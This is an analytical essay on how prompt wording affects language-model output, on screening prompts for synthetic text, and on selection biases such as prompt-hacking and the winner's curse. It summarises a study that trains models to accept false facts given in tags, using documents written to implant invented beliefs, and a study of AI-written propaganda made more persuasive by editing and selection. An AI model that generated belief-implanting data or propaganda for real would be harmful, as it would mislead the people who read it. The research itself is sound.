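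In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with questions about opinions and values. They tested models from four open families at temperature 0. Some variants of a question changed the option labels, so they counted "1" and "A" as the same answer when both referred to the same option. Consistency, the share of a question's variants that received its most common answer, averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values.

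Part of this result may be another scoring artifact. When the team shuffled the order of the options, consistency on factual questions fell to 0.485, which is surprisingly low because a model that can answer most of the questions correctly should choose the same content wherever it appears. The paper describes converting substituted symbols back to their original meanings, but gives less detail on how it treated an option that moved from A to C. Without the shuffled versions, the averages rise to 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions, so both look fairly steady, though opinions still look less stable. For paraphrases alone the figures are 0.94 and 0.89, and for swapped synonyms they are almost equal.

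Two tests on 2026 models also found moderate stability. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under three paraphrases of the system prompt, between 84% and 89% of the labels matched the originals. Some of the mismatches may be due to sampling variation. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found that paraphrasing caused no reliable shift in four models' choices. This result also concerns decisions, so an answer key cannot explain it. But it rests on average rates, which can hide opposite changes in individual cases, and the paper limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested.

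*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) avoids the scoring problem by defining sensitivity as how much a model's classifications change across rephrasings, which requires no answer key. With free text, someone must still decide whether two outputs differ, and if a model decides, its judgment may also depend on wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two wordings of the judging instructions. GPT-4o-mini's usual preference stayed the same for eight questions out of ten, and GPT-4.1-mini's for seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but wording has more room to affect a choice between two responses than a check against a reference answer.

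### Tests on stronger models

If most prompt sensitivity were a scoring artifact, strong models with easily read answers should show little of it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) supports this prediction. The study tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, one assigned the role of an expert instructor with a prescribed method, and one demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Models that get almost everything right have little room to vary, so a more informative result is that of a small model, which scored between 56.6% and 57.9%, although a true difference of more than two points could not be ruled out.

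In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reach a less reassuring conclusion. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked the models for the letter of the answer. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
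| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures describe bad cases, because the team reports the most damaging variant for each kind of change. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and each prompt ran only once, so some of the difference is due to chance. Even so, a nine-point loss is hard to attribute entirely to scoring when the expected answer is one letter.

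Hua and colleagues disagree less with the other two studies than it appears, because they changed only the text around each question. Romanou and colleagues also changed the questions, and a typing error in a question can obscure the fact that decides the answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the questions, and only a minority of its models gave the same answer to every version. Several of those consistent models were also inaccurate. Hua and colleagues' tests are closer to the situation of a business with a fixed template and clean data, while the other two studies are closer to that of a chatbot that receives whatever its users type.

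More reasoning does not reliably make models less sensitive to wording. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from three damaging kinds of change fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models score recorded robot behaviour against a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrase in that test, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

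Some later researchers accept the scoring argument as advice on method but not the claim that wording is harmless. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) cites the argument alongside a newer finding by Xie and colleagues that word choice alone can change output quality. Its experiment checks correctness by running the programs the model wrote and comparing their numerical results, rather than by using text matching or a model judge.

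### Whether people are just as brittle

Even if wording changes a model's answers, that may not be a defect, because people also respond to how a question is put. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same reworded instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion in a text. Five open models answered each item 100 times under each prompt. The team also recruited people in the United States and collected ten answers from them per item and prompt. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task.

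Li and colleagues compared the answers to each rewording with the answers to the original prompt using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. The table shows most of the results for offensiveness. The final column shows whether a statistical test found a change in the human ratings.

| Change to the instructions | Divergence, people | Divergence, five models | Detectable change in people? |
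|---|---|---|---|
| "or" becomes "and" before the last label | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 | No |
| "Please be careful with your rating" added | 0.30 | 0.04–0.15 | No |
| "offensive" misspelt as "offensiv" in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 | No |
| Labels in capitals | 0.30 | 0.11–0.45 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 | Yes |
| Definitions added | 0.33 | 0.16–0.33 | Yes |
| Confidence score requested | 0.33 | 0.19–0.43 | Yes |
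| Five labels become a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 | Yes |

The human figures look high because ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution. Two groups of ten people would differ noticeably even if they read identical instructions, and swapping "or" for "and" gave a divergence of 0.31. The human figures rise little above that level. Over both tasks, their standard deviation was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the models.

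People and models both changed their ratings when the labels or the scale changed, which is reasonable, since a seven-point scale requires a different answer from five verbal labels. The models differed from people most clearly on trivial changes. Removing one letter from "offensive" moved Falcon3-7B's ratings almost as far as changing the scale did (0.51 against 0.55), but had no detectable effect on people. The misspelling also barely affected Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model.

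The abstract of *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* correctly describes people as less affected by typing errors and reversed labels, but readers could take this to mean that people were unaffected. Reversing the labels shifted their offensiveness ratings, and in the emotion task both a misspelt label and a request to be careful shifted their answers. Some of these results may be false positives, because the team ran 18 tests at a threshold that produces about one false positive in 20, and treated all answers as independent although each person gave about twenty.

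The comparison suggests that a better standard than zero sensitivity is whether people would react in a similar way. By this standard, a model isn't brittle if its ratings change when the definitions do, but it has a defect if they change because a letter is missing. A human-like reaction can still bias the results. Survey researchers have long known that the order of the options affects people's answers, and they treat this as a source of error.

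## The case for discarding prompts that produce red flags

The main argument for screening prompts is that rejecting a faulty prompt early should take less work than correcting the texts afterwards, because a fault that comes from the prompt can recur throughout a batch.

Suppose a shop needs 10,000 product descriptions and reading one takes a minute. Testing ten candidate prompts with 20 outputs each takes 200 minutes, while reading all 10,000 finished descriptions takes about 167 hours, not counting corrections. If each correction takes five minutes, the test saves time if it prevents more than 40 bad descriptions, or 0.4% of the total. The advantage is smaller for small jobs, since a shop that needs only 200 descriptions could read them all in the time the test takes.

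Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument in *Working with AI to persuade*, after using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write messages encouraging COVID-19 vaccination. They warned that developing a prompt takes time, but argued that a health agency could then reuse it at scale and build a library of prompts for later campaigns. Of 30 messages from simple prompts, four were usable without editing, meaning they were accurate, relevant and tried to persuade. A prompt that included two sample messages produced 16 usable messages out of 52. At those rates, collecting 10,000 usable messages would take about 75,000 attempts with the simple prompts and about 32,500 with the samples. Both tests were small, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider.

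The prompt with sample messages raised the share of relevant messages from 40% to 88%, but the share of accurate ones fell from 73% to 58%. The scoring may explain part of that fall, because messages with no factual content counted as accurate, and the simple prompts often produced short messages with few facts. Someone who screened only for false claims might have kept the less useful prompts.

### Faults that are hard to clean up afterwards

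The cost argument is weaker for faults that software can remove, which is easiest when the fault takes the same form in every text. In *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts in the style of Twitter posts. Some answers began with phrases like "Sure, here you go:", so the team deleted everything up to the first colon.

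Missing variety is much harder to fix. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) gives an extreme example from a set of 10,000 model-written requests. Four near-identical wordings of a request for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* account for 744 of them, and requests for a story about an inventor who can translate animal languages account for another 178. Software can delete the copies, but that leaves fewer texts, and rerunning the prompt to replace them will probably produce similar texts.

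Veselovsky and colleagues tried both changing the prompt and filtering the output. They trained a small classifier on each set of generated texts and tested how well it recognised sarcasm in real posts, averaging its F1 scores for sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts. Texts from a simple prompt covered few topics and often signalled sarcasm with an "Oh" or a "Wow", and the classifier trained on them scored 0.48. Adding a real post to each prompt as a starting point raised the score to 0.55. The team then ran software trained to detect machine-written text on this second set and discarded the texts it flagged. The score fell to 0.26, well below the 0.43 that a classifier would get by labelling everything non-sarcastic.

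The abstract's claim that filtering improved the classifiers contradicts these results. One bad filter doesn't discredit filtering in general. The team suggests that a better one might work, though no filter could have added topics that the model never wrote about.

The number of texts requested in a prompt can also affect variety. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compares requesting one example per prompt with requesting twenty, using software requirements generated to train classifiers. Requesting twenty made the examples more varied and raised the classifiers' F1 by 6 to 43.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A likely reason is that each example in a list becomes part of the input for the next, whereas separate runs all start from the same prompt.

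### How projects have screened their prompts

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, built a collection of more than six million texts for testing software that tries to detect machine writing. Their templates had a blank for a title, as in "Write a recipe for ___". They screened the templates as follows:

1. They wrote templates for eight kinds of text, including recipes, news articles and poems, with one version for chat models and another for models that only continue a text.
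2. They generated texts with 11 models and read ten per model for each kind. They looked for text stuck in a loop, for meta-commentary (remarks about the task itself) and for other signs of machine writing.
3. Where they found a problem, they looked for a change in the prompt that would solve it, and checked whether the change made the output of other models worse.
4. They rewrote the templates and started the review again, completing two rounds in all.

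Chat models did better when the prompt told them not to repeat the title, and the other models did better when it named the website that the text supposedly came from. In each round, the team reviewed ten texts for each of 11 models and eight kinds of text. That is 880 texts, or about one for every 580 in the collection before the team added deliberately altered copies. Some loops and meta-commentary remained, and the team also filtered out failed texts at the end. They call the improvement in quality significant and urge others to do the same, but their account of the review does not give the number of faults before and after it.

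Dugan and colleagues repaired their prompts, whereas Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *EMTeC*, discarded theirs. They were preparing an experiment that tracked people's eye movements as they read machine-written texts without knowing the origin of the texts. The team wrote 106 prompts and ran each through three small models with up to five decoding methods (ways of choosing the next token), which gave 14 outputs per prompt. They dropped a prompt if even one of its 14 outputs

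- consisted of a single word or one short sentence,
- repeated the question or the prompt,
- referred to itself as the work of an AI, or
- had a first-person narrator.

Bolliger and colleagues also balanced the types of text and ended up with 42 prompts. A first-person narrator is hardly a fault in a short story, so the rule against one makes sense only for this experiment. The requirement that all 14 outputs pass is also very strict. If each output had an independent 5% chance of breaking a rule, about half of all prompts would fail. This strictness was practical because the 14 outputs were the same texts that people would read in the experiment. Unlike a shop, the researchers did not have to guess what a prompt would do in thousands of later runs.

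In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to write questions like those in two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP (reasoning about quantities) and CondaQA (reasoning about negation). They read the outputs in two stages. For each promising prompt, one of the three researchers read 16 outputs and counted how many followed the benchmark's guidelines. If the count was low, they changed the prompt and checked again. Once a prompt scored 16 out of 16, or further changes stopped helping, the same researcher read at least 100 outputs from the best version.

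The first prompts the team wrote from scratch produced only four valid questions out of 16 for DROP and six for CondaQA. The team then had the model write eight questions for each passage and used further calls to the model as filters, keeping the first question that passed. After several rounds of improvement, DROP reached 16 out of 16, while CondaQA levelled off at 73% in the larger sample. Asking for a question of each reasoning type, with examples, helped with DROP, but a similar addition sharply reduced the share of valid questions for CondaQA. A fix that works in one screening may therefore need retesting before anyone uses it elsewhere.

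### How many outputs to read

Let q be the share of a prompt's outputs that contain some fault, and n the number of outputs that someone reads. If the outputs are independent, the chance that none of the n contains the fault is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of outputs contain the fault, someone who reads ten has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance of seeing it, or 40%. To have a 95% chance, they must read enough outputs to bring 0.95ⁿ down to 0.05:

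n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That means reading 59. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 10 outputs | In 16 | In 59 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 15% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 56% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

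Reading a handful of outputs is enough to expose a terrible prompt, but it is weak evidence that a good-looking one is safe. A fault that appears in 5% of outputs will spoil about 500 texts in a batch of 10,000, and someone who reads only ten outputs beforehand has a 60% chance of missing it.

Although Dugan and colleagues read only ten outputs per model in their review, they had a good chance of detecting faults common to the chat models. Six of the 11 models were chat models that shared a template, so the reviewers saw 60 outputs from each chat template. If a fault affected 5% of outputs from all six models, they had a 95% chance of seeing it. If it affected 5% of outputs from just one model, the chance fell to 40%, because only ten readings could reveal it.

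Gill and colleagues' DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16 in a small sample, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger one. If 88.7% were the true rate, all 16 questions in a small sample would still be valid about 15% of the time. Such a result becomes more likely when a team tries many prompts and stops at the first perfect score, which is another reason to read a fresh, larger sample from the chosen prompt.

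The formula also holds only if readers recognise every fault they see. In a separate comparison, the researcher who had checked the prompts accepted 77% of a set of CondaQA questions, while outside specialists accepted 65%. If a reader notices only four out of five faulty texts, a fault that occurs in 5% of texts is noticed in only 4%, and a 95% chance of catching it requires reading 74 texts instead of 59. The sample also has to resemble the full job, because ten descriptions of kettles may show nothing wrong with a template that fails on clothing.

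Some flaws appear only across a whole set of texts. The generated questions that passed Gill and colleagues' checks were still generally easier for models than the human-written ones. On DROP, for example, GPT-4o scored 85 on the generated questions and 62 on the originals. Checking each question for validity would not have revealed this, because every question could be valid even if the set as a whole was too easy.

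A fault in the output doesn't always mean that the prompt needs replacing. In a comment on Apollo Research's May 2026 post *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a reader complained that many documents from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 stopped mid-sentence after 200 to 300 words. The cause turned out to be an output-format setting in the service the reader was using to access the model. A trial run is a good way to notice such a fault before it affects a whole batch, but discarding prompts in response could have eliminated several good ones without fixing the problem.

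### Filtering texts instead of prompts

Many projects put most of their effort into checking the generated texts. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents software for generating training data, describes the usual pattern as rejection sampling, in which projects generate more texts than they need and keep those that pass. The checks range from software that tests whether a record is valid JSON to model judges that score relevance.

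Screening works well when a fault is easy to define. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025), another project on detecting machine writing, had the model rewrite any text that was repetitive, nonsensical, or less than half or more than twice as long as the original. The team then read 100 texts for each kind of writing, and 99.5% passed. That reading cost about $500 of the roughly $5,000 total.

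Faults that need expert judgement take more work to remove. Six computer scientists checked the candidate tasks for *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for survey writing, and cut them from 322 to 129 and then to 96. One common problem was a question so detailed that it revealed the checklist for marking the answer. Reading every candidate twice is practical for a few hundred tasks but not for ten thousand product descriptions.

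A filtered set can still contain many faults. *Agent-R²* (2026), which generates office tasks for AI agents, includes a manual audit of 100 examples that had passed its filters. In 14 of them, the questions only partly matched the work they were meant to represent, for example by leaving out an important cross-check.

Filtering can also change the mix of texts. If a filter rejects half of the poems and almost none of the recipes, the final set will have too few poems. *NeMo Data Designer* recommends correcting this by adjusting the prompts' inputs and how often the software draws each one. So even a project that relies on filtering may have to adjust its prompts.

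A few pipelines have no written prompt to screen. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce a new document related to an existing one, without any instructions (*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*). They found excessive repetition in about 4% of the model's documents, compared with 1.8% of real ones. Verifiable factual errors appeared in 15.1% of documents from a smaller training run and 8.7% from a larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. There was no wording to change, so the improvement had to come from training on more data. The figures for real documents also suggest that a rule allowing no faults would reject some human writing.

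*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) trains models to act as if any statement between special tags in the prompt were true, so that researchers can test how a model behaves when it holds a false belief. The training required documents that treat invented facts as established, such as the claim that light travels more slowly than sound.

For each false fact, Claude Opus 4.8 described a world in which it was true and listed 18 types of document that might mention the fact. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote the documents, combining those types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. These make 1,296 possible combinations, so the variety comes from the prompts. An editing pass removed placeholders, meta-commentary, hedging and any hint of the truth. Software then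 dropped documents that were extremely short or contained strings that would reveal their origin. The median fact had 497 documents left, out of a target of 500.

Here, screening for false claims would have rejected exactly the prompts that worked. The editing pass also removed hedging, which a user worried about accuracy might want to keep. Whether a feature of the output is a red flag depends on the text's purpose, and a screener needs to decide that before reading any samples.

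### Official tone as a criterion

"Official-sounding" is mostly an informal criterion. People may recognise the tone of a press release, but neither Dugan and colleagues nor Bolliger and colleagues list that tone as a reason to reject a prompt.

The nearest published criteria are self-reference, which Bolliger and colleagues used, and meta-commentary, which Dugan and colleagues looked for and Sutradhar and Roger edited out. Both are fairly easy to spot and have reached the public in texts that nobody screened. Anchorage Daily News' *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024) describes an Amazon product whose name began "I'm sorry as an AI language model I cannot complete this task". But both are signs that a machine wrote the text, and screening for them would miss a paragraph that sounds exactly like a council announcement but contains neither.

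Formal register is closer to what people seem to mean by "official-sounding", but Sutradhar and Roger deliberately requested it, as "formal/encyclopedic" was one of their six registers. Karinshak and colleagues also had reason to want an official tone. They tried adding government health messages to their prompts as examples, and they complained that the simple prompts often produced short, casual output. If they had dropped every prompt whose output read like an official statement, they might have lost some of their best ones.

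A more useful test would compare the output with the kind of writing the job requires. Veselovsky and colleagues did something similar when three of them read hundreds of generated and real sarcastic posts and noted the differences, including a style that made the generated ones easy to pick out. A shop could compare a prompt's output with twenty product descriptions it already likes, and reject the prompt for producing official-sounding text only if those descriptions don't sound official.

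## The case against choosing prompts by their output

Someone who keeps only the prompts whose output looks right is also selecting for output that matches their own beliefs. Suppose the council employee writing about the tram line believes it opened in 2019, when it opened in 2020. Screening for false claims would remove the prompts whose output gives the correct year. Readers of the finished text see only the output that was kept, so they can't tell that the model often gave a different answer.

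Choosing prompts by their output does little harm when the text is a product. A shop that tries ten prompts and keeps the best description of a kettle misleads nobody. The practice becomes a serious problem when someone treats the output as evidence about the world or about the model. For example, a study of how often models make false claims would underestimate the rate if it dropped prompts whose output contained false claims.

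### Prompt-hacking

*Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper by Kosch and Feger (2025), uses that name for adjusting a prompt until the model gives a desirable result, and compares the practice to p-hacking in statistics. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A single test of an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of such effects has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one, and readers who see only that result can't know about the other 19 tests. Rewording a prompt gives a researcher another test with very little effort.

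Kosch and Feger also coin the term "PARKing", for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes. Researchers can do this without meaning to, because a prompt seems to work when it gives the answer they expect and to need fixing when it doesn't. Drawing on the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, Kosch and Feger criticise researchers for not reporting how many prompts failed, or how the successful one differed.

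They go much further in their conclusion, advising researchers to avoid language models for most data analysis ("just don't do it") because the models have biases and give varying output. The paper contains no experiment, and variation alone is a weak reason for such a ban, since researchers can measure it with repeated runs. The complaint about unreported prompts has better support. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals for papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, such as whether a post is offensive. They found 27 papers with 50 such tasks. In eight of the papers, researchers had refined their prompts by informal trial and error against reference data, such as labels from human readers. Many papers left out key details such as the exact prompt. One team had rerun the model until it produced a number, and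 another had discarded data that set off a content filter. These counts cover only what researchers reported, so the number of prompts they tried and dropped without mention is unknown.

### How often a reasonable set-up gives a wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much damage such choices can do. They studied annotation, in which a model labels each text in a collection. Researchers then test whether the labels differ between two groups of texts, such as whether sentences in Conservative Party manifestos are more often labelled economically right-wing than sentences in Labour manifestos. Baumann and colleagues call it "LLM hacking" whenever the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not.

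Write φ for one set-up, Φ for the collection of all reasonable set-ups, and L(φ) for a score that is 1 if the conclusion is wrong and 0 if it is right. The paper defines two measures:

risk = the average of L(φ) over all φ in Φ

feasibility = 1 if at least one φ in Φ gives a particular wrong conclusion, and 0 otherwise

The risk applies to an honest researcher who picks a reasonable set-up at random, while feasibility applies to a dishonest one who tries them all and reports whichever gives the desired result.

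The team ran 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies on 18 models, from small ones with a billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each task had five to seven prompts, some taken from earlier research and others written as paraphrases. The team used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts, and compared every result with the one from human labels. The table shows the average error rates of GPT-4o and the smallest Llama model. The last column shows how often at least one of all the set-ups produced the error.

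| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Feasible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 94.4% of hypotheses with no difference |
| No difference where human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 98.1% of hypotheses with a difference |
| A difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 68.3% of hypotheses with a difference |

Baumann and colleagues combine the three rates into a single risk figure by adding them and dividing by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The result is about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random labelling would give 53%, so the smallest models barely improve on guessing.

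The 31% figure needs some care, because "wrong" here means that the model's labels and the human labels gave results on different sides of the significance threshold. A p-value of 0.04 from the human labels and 0.06 from the model's labels counts as an error, although the two results are nearly the same. The team also tested directly whether the two estimates differed, and found a reliable difference in only 58% to 66% of the cases they had counted as errors, so a third or more of the errors may be near misses. About half of the hypotheses also came from automatic splits of the texts, for example by length or by whether they contained a common word, rather than from information such as an author's party.

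The 94.4% figure depends heavily on the number of set-ups, which is 90 (18 models with five prompts each). If each set-up had only the usual 5% chance of a false positive, and their errors were independent, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. Real set-ups label the same texts, so their errors overlap, but a search this wide would find false positives even among excellent models. According to the abstract, a handful of paraphrases is enough to make virtually anything look significant, but the figure also depends on a free choice among 18 models, some of them very weak.

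With only the seven best models, false positives were feasible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no difference, and missed effects for 68.1% of those with one. This is stronger evidence for the objection, because a reviewer would probably accept any of these models as sensible and have no reason to suspect that the others had given a different answer.

Researchers have a similar freedom when they use models to stand in for survey respondents. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, re-examined a published study of this kind with 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between the pattern of associations in the simulated answers and the pattern in human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could report that models imitate people very well or rather badly. In a separate test of 252 set-ups, those that ranked participants accurately often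 did poorly on another criterion, such as matching the spread of answers. These set-ups differed in model, temperature, amount of personal detail in the prompt and number of questions asked at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of wording.

### Small average effects still leave room for choice

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in errors, which seems hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. The figure comes from a regression that predicts whether a set-up will lead to a wrong conclusion, and which explains 15.4% of the variation in errors. Of that 15.4%, differences between tasks account for 20.8% and the accuracy of the labels for 7.7%. Whether the prompt includes worked examples accounts for 0.1%, and whether its instructions are detailed or short accounts for 0.01%.

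The regression includes only these last two features of the prompt and leaves out the choice of paraphrase. It also treats accuracy as a separate factor, so if a better prompt reduces errors by making the labels more accurate, the regression counts that reduction as an effect of accuracy rather than of the prompt. Prompts do affect accuracy. For a given model, the best and worst prompts differed by more than ten points of F1 on average.

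Even if a complete regression attributed none of the variance in errors to prompt choice, researchers could still manipulate their results by choosing among prompts. For example, five paraphrases might each lead to a wrong conclusion for 30% of hypotheses, but not the same 30%. Knowing which paraphrase a researcher used would not help a reader predict an error, so it would explain none of the variance. But if the errors are independent, at least one of the five paraphrases gives a wrong conclusion for 83% of hypotheses (1 − 0.7⁵). A researcher who sees all five results before choosing could select a wrong conclusion in any of those cases, while one who picks a paraphrase in advance has a 30% chance of error.

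### The best of ten equal prompts

An honest screener faces a milder problem, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each has a true fault rate of 20%. The screener reads 25 outputs from each and keeps the prompt with the fewest faults. The average prompt will show five faults, but some will show fewer by luck. The probability that a given prompt shows exactly k faults is

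P(k) = C(25, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 25 outputs are faulty. Adding the probabilities for zero, one and two faults gives 9.8%. The chance that all ten prompts show three or more faults is therefore 0.902¹⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the best-looking prompt shows two faults or fewer, and two is the most likely number. The screener sees a fault rate of about 8%.

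The worst-looking prompt will typically show eight faults, or 32%. The prompt that showed 8% will produce about 2,000 faulty texts in a batch of 10,000, not the 800 that the trial suggested. A screener who sees only the 8% and the 32% will naturally but wrongly conclude that the wording matters a great deal and that the trial found an excellent prompt.

Fresh outputs correct the estimate. If the screener runs the winning prompt another 100 times, about 20 of the new outputs will have faults, because the luck of the first trial doesn't carry over. The new outputs have to stand alone, since pooling them with the original 25 would still give a rate of about 18%. A larger first trial also helps. For ten equal prompts with a true fault rate of q and n outputs each, the rate that the best one shows is roughly

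q − 1.54 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

If draws follow a bell curve, the highest or lowest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations from the mean. The chosen prompt's measured rate is about 14% with 100 outputs per prompt and about 17% with 400.

Screening can pick a good prompt and still overestimate how good it is. Suppose five of ten prompts have a fault rate of 10% and the other five have a rate of 30%. A screener who read 25 outputs from each and chose the prompt with the fewest faults would pick one of the better prompts more than 98% of the time. However, the chosen prompt would show a fault rate of about 4% on average in those outputs, less than half its true rate.

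Some software automates this kind of search by rewriting a prompt many times and keeping the version with the best score. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates how large an improvement luck alone would produce in such a search. With nine candidates scored on 100 questions, the median gain from luck was 2.6 points. With 20 candidates scored on 50 questions, it was 6.2 points, and one time in twenty the gain would exceed 9.8. In another run, the best of three candidates gained 6.0 points, more than luck would usually produce, and it still gained 4.4 points on questions not used in the selection. Some gains are therefore real, but the score used to select a prompt isn't enough to identify them.

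Very small trials may not distinguish between candidate prompts. In some runs in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), six to nine prompts tied for the best score on 16 test items, and the software kept the first of them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends using one set of labelled texts to choose a prompt and another to report how well it performs. Gill and colleagues' second, larger reading of their chosen prompts served much the same purpose.

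### Discarding outputs as well as prompts

Selection can change the answer to a research question even when the researchers are open about it. An early example is the survey experiment in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), conducted with 8,221 people in the United States in December 2021. The researchers took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write three articles on the topic of each. The prompts contained a sentence or two from the original article and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. Respondents said whether they agreed with the article's main claim, for instance that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

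The team also tried two kinds of human help. They edited the prompts, stating the main claim in plain English and correcting the language of the examples, and they discarded some of the output.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles from the original prompts | 43.5% |
| Only those that made the intended claim (16 of 18) | 45.6% |
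| All GPT-3 articles from the edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, from the edited prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3 would have appeared about four points less persuasive than the human propagandists in a paper that reported only the unselected articles from the original prompts, and about five points more persuasive in one that reported only the best articles from the edited prompts. Both results are accurate, but they are answers to different questions. Goldstein and colleagues wanted to know what a propagandist could achieve, and a propagandist would edit prompts and throw away weak articles, so the selection was realistic. They also published every figure. Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), also separates the results with and without human help.

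The 52.7% is probably a little too high because the team used the same survey answers to pick the best article on each topic and to report how persuasive it was. If they divided readers evenly, about 390 people read each article, and luck would make the highest-scoring of three equally persuasive articles look about two points better than it was. The selected articles scored 6.3 points above the average for edited prompts, so most of that gain is probably real. GPT-3 is so old that these figures are weak evidence about current models, but choosing the best of several outputs inflates a result in the same way for any model.

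### Rules, logs and retests

People who screen prompts can reply that the problem is hidden selection, and that they can select openly. The simplest way to do this is to write down the rules before reading any output. "Drop a prompt if its output repeats the question" leaves much less room for the screener's expectations than "drop anything that seems off". The rule still shapes the result, but readers can judge the rule.

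Unlike a rule alone, a log of rejected prompts and their outputs lets readers see how many prompts were tried and whether the rejected ones gave a different answer. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report every combination of model and prompt they tried. Kosch and Feger recommend preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before the study begins, and suggest including the prompts and any later changes to them.

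Preregistration offers less protection here than in an ordinary experiment. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that it normally works because the data don't exist yet. But anyone can run an existing model in private, find the prompt that gives the desired answer and then register it. They propose that researchers register their prompts and a list of acceptable model families, then run the study on the first suitable model released after they register.

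Thomas and colleagues tested whether a false result on one model would recur on the next, using two questions with known answers. In one, models had to say whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, all of which the team assumed were written by people. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. The team ran 11 set-ups on 20 models. A set-up that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% for each. In a trial they preregistered, six of seven false results disappeared on the next model. Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher would have waited an average of two weeks for a new model.

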